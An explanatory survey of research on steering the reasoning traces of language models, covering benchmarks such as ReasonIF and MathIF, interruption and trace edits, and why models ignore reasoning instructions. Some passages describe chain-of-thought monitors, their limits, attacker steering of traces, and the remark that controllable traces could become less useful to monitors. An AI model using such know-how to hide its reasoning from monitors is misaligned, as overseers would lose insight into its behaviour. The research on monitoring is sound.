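# Steering the reasoning of language models, by instruction and by external monitors

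## What does it mean to steer a model's reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. This text is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a hard mathematics or programming problem, the trace can run to many pages of calculations, false starts and checks. Steering the reasoning means changing the course of this text from outside. A user might ask for a particular way of working before the model starts, or send a correction while it is still writing. A separate program might also replace a wrong step with a correct one.

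Special markers open and close the trace in the raw output. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for instructions about reasoning, defines the trace as every token between those markers and the main response as every token after them. The main response can be correct even when the trace breaks an instruction. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was given the sum 10 + 5 and told to reason in fewer than five words. Its trace began with a remark about the instruction that already exceeded the limit, but its answer, 15, was correct.

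### Why earlier text matters

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step the model takes in the question and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the next step begins. For a question q and an output of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole output is the product of the single steps:

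P(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on the tokens before it. If someone changes an early token, the model computes all the later probabilities from the changed text. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote a token, so a sentence that an outside program inserts into the trace affects the later factors in the same way as the model's own sentences.

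The trace also helps the model solve the problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, describes it as a working memory. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, a type of neural network that computes each token by running through a fixed stack of layers from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads that token. Any long enough chain of steps in which each depends on the last must therefore pass through the trace at some point. This argument applies only to hard tasks, and even then it guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. Editing the trace may have no effect on an easy problem that the model could solve without writing anything down.

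In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, then started the reasoning trace with the opening tokens of a compliant example. Even a single token substantially raised compliance in the text that followed, on average over eight kinds of instruction, and longer openings added a little more. Compliance rose comparatively little for an instruction to leave out a certain word.

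A short notation keeps the cases apart. The uninterrupted case is

M(q) → (r, a)

where M is the reasoning model, q the question, r the complete reasoning trace and a the final answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, describe the steered case in two stages. The model generates part of its trace, generation stops, someone inserts a piece of text, and the model continues. In slightly simplified form:

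M(q, partial r, i) → (rest of r, a)

Here "partial r" is the trace up to the point of interruption, i is the inserted signal, and "rest of r" is the reasoning the model writes after the signal. Both the rest of the trace and the answer may differ from what the model would have produced without the interruption. Wu and colleagues set the point of interruption as a fraction of the full trace, from 0.1 to 0.9, so they can insert the same signal early or late.

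Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, write the uninterrupted case as (r, a) ~ M(·|q), where ~ means "drawn at random from". The same model may reason differently about the same question even without a signal, so one changed trace is weak evidence that a signal had an effect. Li and Goyal sample eight completions for each question and average the results.

### Measuring the effect of a signal

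Steerability of reasoning is how far an outside signal changes a model's reasoning in the intended way, without unwanted changes. Measuring it requires comparing the model's reasoning with and without the signal. If a model would reason in English anyway, its compliance with an instruction to do so is no evidence of steerability. Kwon and colleagues built such a comparison into their word-limit test. They set each model's limit at the 20th percentile of the lengths of the traces it wrote without instructions, so a model that ignores the limit still scores about 20%.

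Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, turned the comparison into a formula, for personality traits rather than for reasoning. They put statements of a trait such as conscientiousness into the prompt as principles, ask the model yes-or-no questions about that trait, and compare the answers with those of the same model without the principles. Their index is

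steerability = (distance from unsteered behaviour to the extreme − distance from steered behaviour to the extreme) ÷ (distance between the two opposite extremes)

where "the extreme" is the behaviour of a model that gives every answer in the requested direction. The index runs from −1 to 1. It is negative when the prompt pushes the model away from the target, and it stays small for a model that already sits near the extreme, however closely that model follows the prompt.

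An average can hide cases in which steering pushes the model in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore computes the difference steering makes in each case and reports the fraction of cases in which that difference is negative. The paper studies a method that changes the network's internal activations instead of its text. For corrections to a reasoning trace, the equivalent would be the share of problems on which the model ends up further from the intended course than it would have without them.

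An intervention may also change a model's answer simply because any disturbance would. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, neutralised a component of DeepSeek-14B's activations that they had associated with identifying security vulnerabilities in code. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised randomly chosen components. Only the excess is attributable to the particular component, and with so few cases it narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.051). A test of inserted text needs a similar control, such as an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

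The definition also covers unwanted changes. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) judges a steering method by whether it moves the output towards the target while the model stays fluent and keeps following other instructions. For reasoning, the obvious things to measure are correctness and length. Wu and colleagues measure the probability that the answer after an interruption is right and the number of tokens the model generates from the interruption to the end. A message that shortens the reasoning but makes the final answer wrong still counts as steering, even though it has damaged the reasoning.

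*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of steerability by who steers the model. Authorised steerability lets builders and users get the behaviour they intend, while unauthorised steerability lets attackers elicit behaviour that the builders have disallowed. If an operator can redirect a reasoning trace by inserting one sentence, an attacker with the same access may be able to as well.

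### Instructions, messages and edits

Without steering, a model solving 17 × 6 − 20 might write that 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, their sum is 102, and 102 minus 20 is 82.

The user can give an instruction beforehand, such as a request to number every step. In the notation, the partial trace is then empty and the signal is part of the prompt. If the model follows the instruction, it writes the same calculations as numbered lines and still answers 82. Instructions are easy to give and need no access to the system that runs the model. However, the user has to know in advance what to ask for, and the models that Kwon and colleagues tested mostly failed to follow the instructions.

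A message sent while the model is reasoning can carry information that nobody had at the start. Suppose that after "10 × 6 is 60" the user writes that the second number should be 5, not 6. Part of the existing trace is now useless, and the right answer is now 65. Wu and colleagues likewise design their updates to change the correct answer, so that a model cannot succeed by ignoring them. In one of their programming problems, the update changes the lowest score that a jury can award from 0 to 1. They also send messages with no new facts. Some ask the model to answer faster, and others close the reasoning block so that the model has to answer at once.

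An outside system can edit a model's reasoning directly, without sending it a message. Suppose the model writes that 7 × 6 is 48, and would probably go on to get 108 and then 88. A program that rechecks each product replaces the 48 with 42 and lets the model continue from the edited trace, from which it can reach 82. The 42 is off-policy text, meaning text that the reasoner (the model being steered) would probably not have written itself. Here the off-policy text is only two digits, but Li and Goyal study traces in which a second model has written a whole stretch, which they call the steer. An outside system can also discard text and let the reasoner try again, choose among several continuations, or stop the run. Any such change during generation is an intervention.

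Some interventions fall between a message and an edit. Wu and colleagues write most of their updates directly into the trace, inside tags that they have told the model about in its general instructions. They do this because a new user turn would close the reasoning block, and some models, including Qwen3, support only one such block per answer. The tags mark the text as the user's, unlike the corrected 42, which looks like the model's own work. In some experiments they also add a sentence in the model's voice confirming that the update is genuine, which combines a message with an edit.

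### Steering the final text

Much of the work on steerability concerns the finished text and not the reasoning behind it. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, a paper at the AAAI 2026 conference, ask models to rewrite texts and treat each text as a point in a "goal-space". The axes are measurable attributes, namely reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the source text s, the user's goal g and the model's output o. The steering error is the straight-line distance between g and o. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the line from s to g and a part at right angles to that line:

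miscalibration = (part of the error along the requested direction) ÷ (distance from s to g)

orthogonality = (part of the error at right angles to it) ÷ (distance from s to o)

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshoots or undershoots the requested change, and orthogonality measures side effects. Suppose a user wants a text made harder to read but no more formal. In coordinates of (reading difficulty, formality), the source is at (0.3, 0.3) and the goal is at (0.7, 0.3). The model produces a text at (0.6, 0.5). Reading difficulty falls short by 0.1 of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.25. Formality rises by 0.2, which the user didn't request, and the total movement is 0.36, so orthogonality is about 0.55. The steering error, which is the distance from the output to the goal, is 0.22.

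Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama3.3-70B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). Requests for more difficult text also produced more formal text. Across all four attributes, the model's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for outputs placed at random, and its median orthogonality was 0.718. Larger Llama models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects were only slightly smaller.

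A further experiment shows why side effects should be read together with steering error. The team trained a smaller model to reduce its steering error on two attributes, and the mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Mean orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. But before the training, the model had returned the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases. These cases score as having no side effects even though no steering occurred, which lowered the earlier mean.

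Both concepts also apply to reasoning. A model asked for a shorter trace may cut too much or too little, and its accuracy may fall. But Chang and colleagues remove any reasoning text before they score a response, so their measurements do not cover reasoning.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Steerability is easy to confuse with two other properties of the trace, faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how fully the factors that determined the answer appear in the trace. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behavior from its trace. A trace can have either property without anyone trying to change it.

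*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures a trace's faithfulness by how much it helps a predictor. The predictor sees the model's trace and answer on one question and has to predict its answer on a slightly changed version. Korbak and colleagues note that researchers have used tests of faithfulness as a stand-in for monitorability, but the inference from one to the other is weak. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models the code under analysis, DeepSeek-14B's trace, its final answer and a correct reference answer, and asked whether the model's analysis was right. The jury matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 53%. The jury had all the information but could not use it, so its failure is not evidence about whether the trace was faithful. In a second study,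 a monitor correctly picked out the cases in which a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. However, a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success.

Steerability can vary independently of faithfulness and legibility. A model that switches its trace to capital letters on request may be no more faithful for it, and a trace may be perfectly legible to a monitor that has no means of changing it. But the properties are sometimes related. Steering an answer through the trace works only if the trace influences the answer, which Korbak and colleagues suggest testing by altering the trace and checking whether the output changes. If it rarely does, the trace may only accompany the computation that produces the answer,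 in which case editing the trace would not change the answer. Some researchers have also suggested that greater control over the trace could make it less useful to a monitor.

### Why people want it

Kwon and colleagues argue for making reasoning predictable. A user who can set the language, length and format of the reasoning can read it in their own language, keep its cost within a budget, and build it into other software. A program can also audit the steps one by one if each is written in JSON, a standard machine-readable format, or has its evidence attached. They also expect models that follow instructions in their reasoning to take fewer illegitimate shortcuts, but their experiments measure compliance with format and do not test this. Even correctly formatted steps can leave out whatever produced the answer.

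Correcting an error early saves time and computation. In the arithmetic example, the wrong product made both later figures wrong. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, takes more than six minutes on average to answer a problem from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench on the hardware they used. If a user notices in the first minute that the model has misread the question but can't intervene, they must either wait for a wrong answer or restart and lose the sound part of the trace. Li and Goyal imagine a stronger model correcting a weaker one's misstep partway through a derivation.

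Li and Goyal make a similar suggestion about safety: a human or a second model could turn the reasoning away from an unsafe path instead of ending the run. Ending the run is simpler, but it abandons whatever legitimate task the model was working on. This is only a proposal so far, because their experiments test whether models reach correct answers in mathematics and coding, and they leave unsafe steers for others to study.

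### What a monitor has to do

Few users will read thousands of tokens as they appear, so early correction and safe redirection generally need a monitor, a separate program or model that reads the trace during generation and can trigger an intervention. Korbak and colleagues describe a monitor that reads the trace and flags suspicious cases. The developer's system can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or pass it on for closer review. To steer the reasoning, a monitor has to read, judge, decide and act before the reasoning is finished.

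An external monitor can read only as much of a model's reasoning as the provider makes available. Some providers release only a summary of the trace. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor needs to tell an error the model has settled on from one it goes on to correct. Kwon and colleagues left closed models out of their tests because the providers' interfaces did not supply the traces in October 2025, and Wu and colleagues could not interrupt closed models in the middle of their reasoning. Most experiments on steering therefore use open-weight models.

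Judging can be trivial or very hard. A few lines of code can establish that 7 × 6 is not 48. A verifier is the part of a monitor that checks a stated rule of this type and returns "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". Few rules are this easy to check. In one of the security cases, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters hidden in a text would make a program overflow its memory. The jury of language models, which had the reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis, but both human reviews rejected it.

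Even a correct judgement does not settle whether to step in. Reasoning models often catch their own mistakes, and the next line of the trace might have corrected the 48 without help. The decision also depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where a fresh attempt from the model takes few resources. The same monitor would be a nuisance if every alarm ended an hour of work.

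Then the monitor must choose and carry out an intervention. It could replace the wrong figure, insert a hint to recheck the second product, or delete everything after the last correct step and let the reasoner continue from there. The intervention can fail even when the monitor's reading, judgement and decision were all correct, because the reasoner continues from the altered text according to its own probabilities and may well write 48 again two lines later.

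## Do current models follow instructions about how to reason?

Most tested models usually ignore instructions in the prompt about how to reason, though they follow similar instructions about their answers fairly well. The most direct evidence comes from ReasonIF, a benchmark that Kwon and colleagues released in October 2025.

### The gap between reasoning and answer

ReasonIF consists of 300 pairs of a question and an instruction. The questions range from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. There are six types of instruction: reason in a named language, stay under a word limit, end the reasoning with a set disclaimer, write it as JSON, use only capital letters, or avoid commas. A program can check all of them. The score is the share of outputs that comply:

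compliance = [g(x₁, y₁) + … + g(xₙ, yₙ)] ÷ n

Here n is the number of pairs, xᵢ is an instruction and yᵢ is the model's output. The checker g returns 1 if the relevant part of the output satisfies the instruction, and 0 otherwise. A trace with one comma therefore scores the same as one with a hundred. The score does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

Kwon and colleagues ran the pairs on six open-weight models with 14 billion to 671 billion parameters. In one condition, the instruction applied to the reasoning trace. In the other, it applied to reasoning that the model had to set out in its main response. Compliance averaged 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the response. Qwen3-235B had the highest compliance in the trace, at 25.0%, and reached 78.7% in the response. So the models can often produce an explanation in the requested form, but they rarely do so in the trace.

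To test whether the models had failed to comply because they did not know which text "reasoning" referred to, the team gave three models a prompt that explicitly named the markers around the trace. Compliance hardly changed. According to Van Deventer and colleagues' summary of CoT-Control, a 2026 benchmark, models also largely fail to follow instructions within their reasoning but readily follow them in their final outputs.

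### What a model scores by ignoring the instruction

Compliance in the reasoning trace varied greatly by type of instruction. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time, and every model scored at least about 27% on language instructions. All six models scored zero on instructions to use JSON or capital letters. Lack of ability does not explain the JSON scores, since GPT-OSS-120B followed 75% of the JSON instructions in its main responses.

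The lower language scores are weak evidence of steering. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, so a model that always reasons in English would comply with 27% of them. Always reasoning in English can't explain DeepSeek-R1's perfect score.

Word limits have a similar baseline, of 20%. Suppose a model without a limit writes ten traces of 60, 80, 110, 130, 150, 180, 220, 260, 310 and 400 words. A limit at the 20th percentile could be 100 words, and two of the ten traces would meet it even if the model ignored it.

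This baseline is only approximate. Kwon and colleagues describe a separate limit for each model, but their dataset uses the limits for GPT-OSS-120B, which typically writes the shortest traces of the six. A model whose traces were three times as long as those in the example would score 0% if it ignored the 100-word limit, so a score of 20% from that model could indicate partial compliance.

By these baselines, a model that ignored every instruction, reasoned in English and wrote as briefly as GPT-OSS-120B would satisfy the 14 requests for English and about 11 of the 53 word limits, or 8% of all the pairs. The six models' overall mean of 15.6% is only about twice that.

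### Harder questions and second attempts

Models tended to comply less on the sources of questions where they were less accurate. Kwon and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on the five sources with its compliance in the trace. The correlation was positive for all six models and averaged 0.784, although they had expected no relationship because they assigned the instructions at random.

Length may explain part of this, since a longer trace has more chances to break a rule. When the team controlled for length, all the correlations remained positive, but Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.863 to 0.335 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.387 to 0.101. Each correlation is also based on only five points, one for each source. The strength of the link for any one model is therefore uncertain.

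Telling a model that it has broken an instruction helps only partly. When a trace failed the check, the team showed it to the model, pointed out the failure and asked the question again. Mean compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points, but no model reached 45%. The score could only go up, because the models retried only the cases they had failed. The gain was largest for word limits, but it may be partly accidental there, because on the second attempt models often reasoned about the conversation so far instead of working through the problem again, and so wrote shorter traces. This kind of correction can also steer only the next trace, since it arrives after the first is complete.

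### Obedience and skill in the answer

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had already found that reasoning models' answers comply poorly with instructions. Its benchmark, MathIF (May 2025), adds constraints to 420 mathematics problems. The 15 basic constraints cover length, wording, format, and how the response begins or ends, such as staying under 500 words, using exactly three bullet points or finishing with a given phrase. Again, a program checks each one.

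A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. Under hard accuracy, a response succeeds only if it satisfies every constraint, while soft accuracy is the fraction of constraints it satisfies. A response that meets two of three constraints therefore scores 0 on hard accuracy and 0.67 on soft accuracy. Both measures apply to the response, not the reasoning trace, so they are not directly comparable with the 15.6% from ReasonIF.

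The best of the 23 models, Qwen3-14B, had a hard accuracy of 50.71%. Model size was a poor predictor of accuracy. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 44.05%, slightly more than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning traces.

Fu and colleagues argue that reasoning skill trades off against instruction following. Most models solved fewer problems under constraints; Qwen3-14B fell from 71.43% to 64.29%. The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on long reasoning traces from a stronger model. Its average accuracy in mathematics rose from 13.59% to 23.10%, but its hard accuracy on MathIF fell from 15.95% to 7.86%. Three other base models lost about two points or less after the same kinds of training, but they had started at 10% or lower.

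The length of the reasoning also seems to matter. In another experiment, the team continued training a small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. With responses capped at about 1,000 tokens, the model reached 28.73% in mathematics and 19.05% in hard accuracy. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, its mathematics score was higher, at 39.82%, but its hard accuracy was lower, at 14.29%.

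Yet across the 23 models, better reasoners tend to follow instructions better. The three models that followed instructions best each solved more than two thirds of the problems when there were no constraints, and the three that followed them worst each solved fewer than half. The trade-off appears when a given model receives more reasoning training or an extra constraint, so it does not imply that better reasoners are generally worse at following instructions.

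As one remedy, the team intervened in the trace by appending the word "Wait" and repeating the constraint when the model was about to finish reasoning. This improved Qwen3-32B's compliance with the constraints, raising its hard accuracy from 43.81% to 59.29%, but reduced the share of problems it solved from 70.00% to 63.81%.

A more drastic instruction is to do no reasoning at all. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way, mostly with the separate reasoning mode switched off, and looked for reasoning in the visible text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out at least one step of inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. For the five models whose reasoning mode could be switched off completely, a strict demand for the answer alone raised the share of bare answers to these questions from near zero to roughly 40%, but mean accuracy fell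 by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy was fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Because these results concern visible output, they show that poor control over reasoning extends beyond the trace. The fall in accuracy suggests that some of the removed text was helping the models find the answer.

### Training models to comply

Fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small set of examples, can raise compliance within the reasoning trace. Kwon and colleagues took traces from GPT-OSS-20B and rewrote them to follow instructions, using simple rules for changes such as converting the text to capitals and GPT-4o for changes of language and length. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 238 of these examples raised its compliance from 0.11 to 0.27, while its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Compliance with the capitals instruction rose from zero to 0.35, but compliance with the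 JSON instruction reached only 0.09. After another 715 examples, overall compliance was 0.44 and accuracy was 0.68.

The training examples covered the same six types of instruction as the test, so the model may have learned those formats rather than a general habit of compliance. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a note published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether fine-tuning also improves compliance with other instructions. Fine-tuning on sets of 240 examples raised average compliance with unfamiliar reasoning instructions from 2.9% to 8.8% across four models.

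Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, obtained much larger gains, again on types of instruction that were absent from training. They used six Qwen 3 and Phi 4 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On IFEval, a general instruction-following benchmark, the models before training satisfied 34% to 42% of the constraints in their reasoning and 58% to 92% in their answers. This confirms, with different instructions, the gap reported in ReasonIF.

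The 1,000 reasoning traces used for training were rewritten to fit a requested format, style or type of argument, such as deduction or the voice of Albert Einstein. After training, Qwen3-8B's compliance in the trace rose from 39% to 76%, but its compliance in the answer fell from 87% to 47% and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41% to 17%. Puerto and colleagues attribute part of this decline to overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted too closely to a small training set.

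They recovered most of the lost compliance in the answer by using one adapter (a small set of additional weights) while the model reasoned and another while it answered. For Qwen3-8B, compliance in the answer returned to 86%, but accuracy in mathematics recovered only to 23%. A model that follows instructions in both its reasoning and its answer may therefore still be much worse at mathematics.

The downside was smaller for an instruction to keep secrets out of the reasoning, which has more practical value than a change of format. In one test, the prompt contained confidential information and a password, and the model had to keep both out of its reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-14B leaked them in its reasoning at a rate of 88%, though it almost never revealed the password in its answers. With the two adapters, leakage in the reasoning fell to 10%, and the model became better at releasing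 the information to users who gave the right password. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, leaked more after training than before.

### Newer models

Some newer models comply more often without extra training. In October 2026, Van Deventer and colleagues reported compliance scores for eight instructions about reasoning, in a paper mainly about the effect of a trace's opening tokens. GLM-5.2, the largest model in their main experiments, had a mean score of 50.0%. They also tested a wider panel of twelve models, and the table below shows six of them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column is the mean over all eight instructions, including three not shown.

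| Model | Reason in Spanish | Use capitals | Number sentences | Omit a given word | Avoid first person | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
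| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

GLM-5.2 is an exception in this group. Later versions of a model don't always follow instructions better; DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scores well below DeepSeek-V3.2. Models can also have opposite strengths. Qwen3.6-27B nearly always reasons in Spanish when asked but never managed to leave out a given word, whereas MiniMax-M3 is better at leaving things out than at changing language. The averages hide these differences, so an operator would need to test the particular instruction they care about.

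Most of these scores give partial credit, unlike those in ReasonIF. For capitals, the score is the fraction of letters in upper case, so even ordinary prose scores slightly above zero. The questions were also fairly easy, since 224 of the 240 question-instruction pairs came from two multiple-choice sets on common sense and school science. If compliance falls with difficulty, as it did in ReasonIF, GLM-5.2 would probably comply less than half the time on hard problems. The panel includes only one OpenAI model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and no Anthropic models, so the results don't show how well the leading closed models would do.

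## Why do models fail to follow such instructions?

In Van Deventer and colleagues' tests, more than 63% of the responses that scored below 0.5 broke their instruction with the first token, even when the prompt contained an example of compliant reasoning. This may be because some models begin their reasoning with the same word almost regardless of the instruction. Other researchers suspect that a model attends less to an instruction as its reasoning grows longer, or that training rewards only the final answer and so does not teach the model to control the form of its reasoning. These explanations could all be true, but they predict different failures.

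### The usual opening

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. If a model assigns the probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that could come next, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

At the start of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B gives "Okay" a probability of 99.89%, and "Alright" has nearly all the rest. The entropy of this choice is roughly 0.01 bits, compared with 0 for a certain outcome, 1 bit for a fair coin, and about 17 bits if all 151,936 tokens the model chooses among were equally likely. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives "Okay" a probability of 99.52%.

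Instructions barely change these figures. Van Deventer and colleagues asked the models to write in capitals, write in Spanish, omit a word, or use leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The probability of "Okay" was still 99.40% for Qwen and 98.48% for OLMo. More than 99% of the traces they sampled under these instructions opened with "Okay" and a comma, and the wording varied only after that.

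The instructions have some effect on the models' predictions. The team took failed responses to four instructions for which nearly every failure starts at the first token: capitals, leetspeak, numbered sentences, and a set marker before each sentence. They compared the probabilities of possible first tokens with and without the instruction. The instruction raised the average probability of compliant tokens for both models and all four formats, but their combined probability still averaged below 0.25%. The questions came from difficult science and expert-level sets, so the effect isn't confined to the easy questions that dominate the team's other experiments.

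### Replacing the opening

The opening of a trace often affects what follows, although a model with a fixed opening could still write "Okay," and then continue in capitals. Van Deventer and colleagues showed this effect in the experiment described earlier, in which they supplied the first tokens of a compliant trace. The table shows mean compliance in the text after 0, 1 or 64 supplied tokens, for six of their eight instructions. The prompt always contained the instruction.

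| Instruction | Qwen3-32B, 0 | Qwen3-32B, 1 | Qwen3-32B, 64 | OLMo-3.1-32B, 0 | OLMo-3.1-32B, 1 | OLMo-3.1-32B, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sentences | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Marker before each sentence | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Marker after each sentence | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Capitals | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
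| Leetspeak | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Both models can reason in Spanish or number their sentences, but they almost never start doing so unaided. When the instruction is to put a marker after each sentence, giving the model the first token of a compliant trace makes almost no difference. Such a trace starts like any other, so the first token gives the model no new pattern to continue. An opening of 64 tokens can include several finished sentences with their markers, so it partly serves as a worked example. The one-token results are therefore better evidence about the effect of the opening itself.

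The models were using the instruction as well as continuing the pattern in the openings, since compliance was lower when the team supplied the same openings without any instruction.

A second experiment left the choice of opening to the model and only ruled out the usual words. Banning a token sets its probability to zero and scales up all the others:

new P(x) = P(x) ÷ (1 − P(banned tokens))

For Qwen, "Okay" and "Alright" together hold 99.84% of the probability when there is an instruction. Banning both multiplies the probability of every other opening by 625, so one that had a probability of 0.1% rises to 62.5%. The weak preference for compliant openings can then determine how the trace begins.

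The ban applied only to the first token, but it raised mean compliance over all eight instructions from 0.078 to 0.254 for Qwen and from 0.029 to 0.225 for OLMo. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it further, to 0.490 for Qwen and 0.374 for OLMo. Without the ban, the same examples raised compliance to only about 0.26 for Qwen and about 0.06 for OLMo. For both models, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the usual opening had kept the examples from having their full effect.

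These averages include some failures. Qwen still scored 0.00 on numbered sentences with both the ban and an example, although supplying one token had raised its score to 0.79. Presumably the model replaced "Okay" with another ordinary word instead of a number. For the marker after each sentence, Qwen scored higher with the example alone (0.69) than with both the example and the ban (0.38). The scores also don't measure whether the final answer is correct, so they don't show how much an unfamiliar opening reduces accuracy.

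GLM-5.2, the most compliant model in these experiments, still breaks many instructions, but a rigid first word can't be the main reason. Its most common opening, "The question", fell from 77.7% of traces without an instruction to 30.0% with one. Supplying a compliant first token lowered its mean compliance from about 0.63 to 0.52 and its score for numbered sentences from 0.77 to 0.05.

### Leaving something out

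Replacing the opening of a reasoning trace helps less consistently when the instruction is to omit something. When a model follows an instruction to use capitals, the pattern is visible from the first word, and each compliant word makes the next one more likely. Avoiding a certain word creates no such pattern, because a trace that has complied so far looks like ordinary reasoning. Opening with "Okay" doesn't usually break such an instruction, so replacing it removes no obstacle. The model must also comply to the end, and can fail after hundreds of correct sentences.

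Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Capitals earn partial credit, but a single forbidden word reduces the score for omission to zero.

Across the twelve models that Van Deventer and colleagues compared, those that did well on one of the two omission instructions tended to do well on the other (rank correlation 0.74). The correlations between omission and the six other instructions averaged −0.29. This suggests that adding a feature to the reasoning and keeping one out are partly separate abilities, though twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion.

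### Distance from the instruction

A model might also start well and then lose track of the instruction. Attention is the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier text. At each step, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, measured how much of this weight falls on the part of the prompt that states a constraint. If m tokens state the constraint and their weights are a₁ to aₘ, then

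constraint attention = (a₁ + … + aₘ) ÷ m

They averaged this quantity over the network's layers. They ran each model twice on the same prompt, once answering directly and once reasoning in writing first, and compared constraint attention while the model wrote its answer. In most cases, constraint attention was lower after reasoning. On average, it dropped more when reasoning had reduced compliance than when reasoning had improved it, especially in the early and middle layers.

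Compliance also fell for nearly all the models they tested. Llama-3-8B's score on IFEval fell from 75.2% to 59.0% when it wrote out its reasoning. The team read more than 1,500 cases to see what had gone wrong. Often the model planned the content carefully but overlooked a simple requirement such as a word limit. In other cases it added a helpful explanation or translation that broke a rule. Reasoning sometimes improved compliance, for instance with valid JSON or a requirement to use a rare letter several times.

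Attention to the constraint falls partly because the text gets longer. If a model spreads its attention evenly over a prompt of 100 tokens, each token receives 1%. After the model has written 900 tokens of reasoning, each receives 0.1%, even though the model still treats the constraint like any other text. Real attention is uneven, but added text still takes a share of the same total. The larger drop in cases of worse compliance is better evidence that lost attention causes the failures, though it is only a correlation. Li and colleagues did not change the attention weights to see whether compliance would recover, and their attention plots come from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

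Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and how much that reasoning changed its compliance. The correlations, computed separately for each model, ranged from −0.18 to 0.15. This suggests that distance isn't the main problem, because if it were, longer reasoning should reduce compliance more.

Fu and colleagues grouped the responses of three reasoning models by trace length and found that compliance fell from the shortest group to the longest. Harder problems could account for this, because they tend to produce both longer traces and more failures. But the team also lengthened a small DeepSeek model's reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems by adding "Wait" each time the model was about to stop. The share of constraints that its answers satisfied fell steadily as the number of extensions rose from two to eight. Difficulty can't explain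 that decline, since the problems stayed the same.

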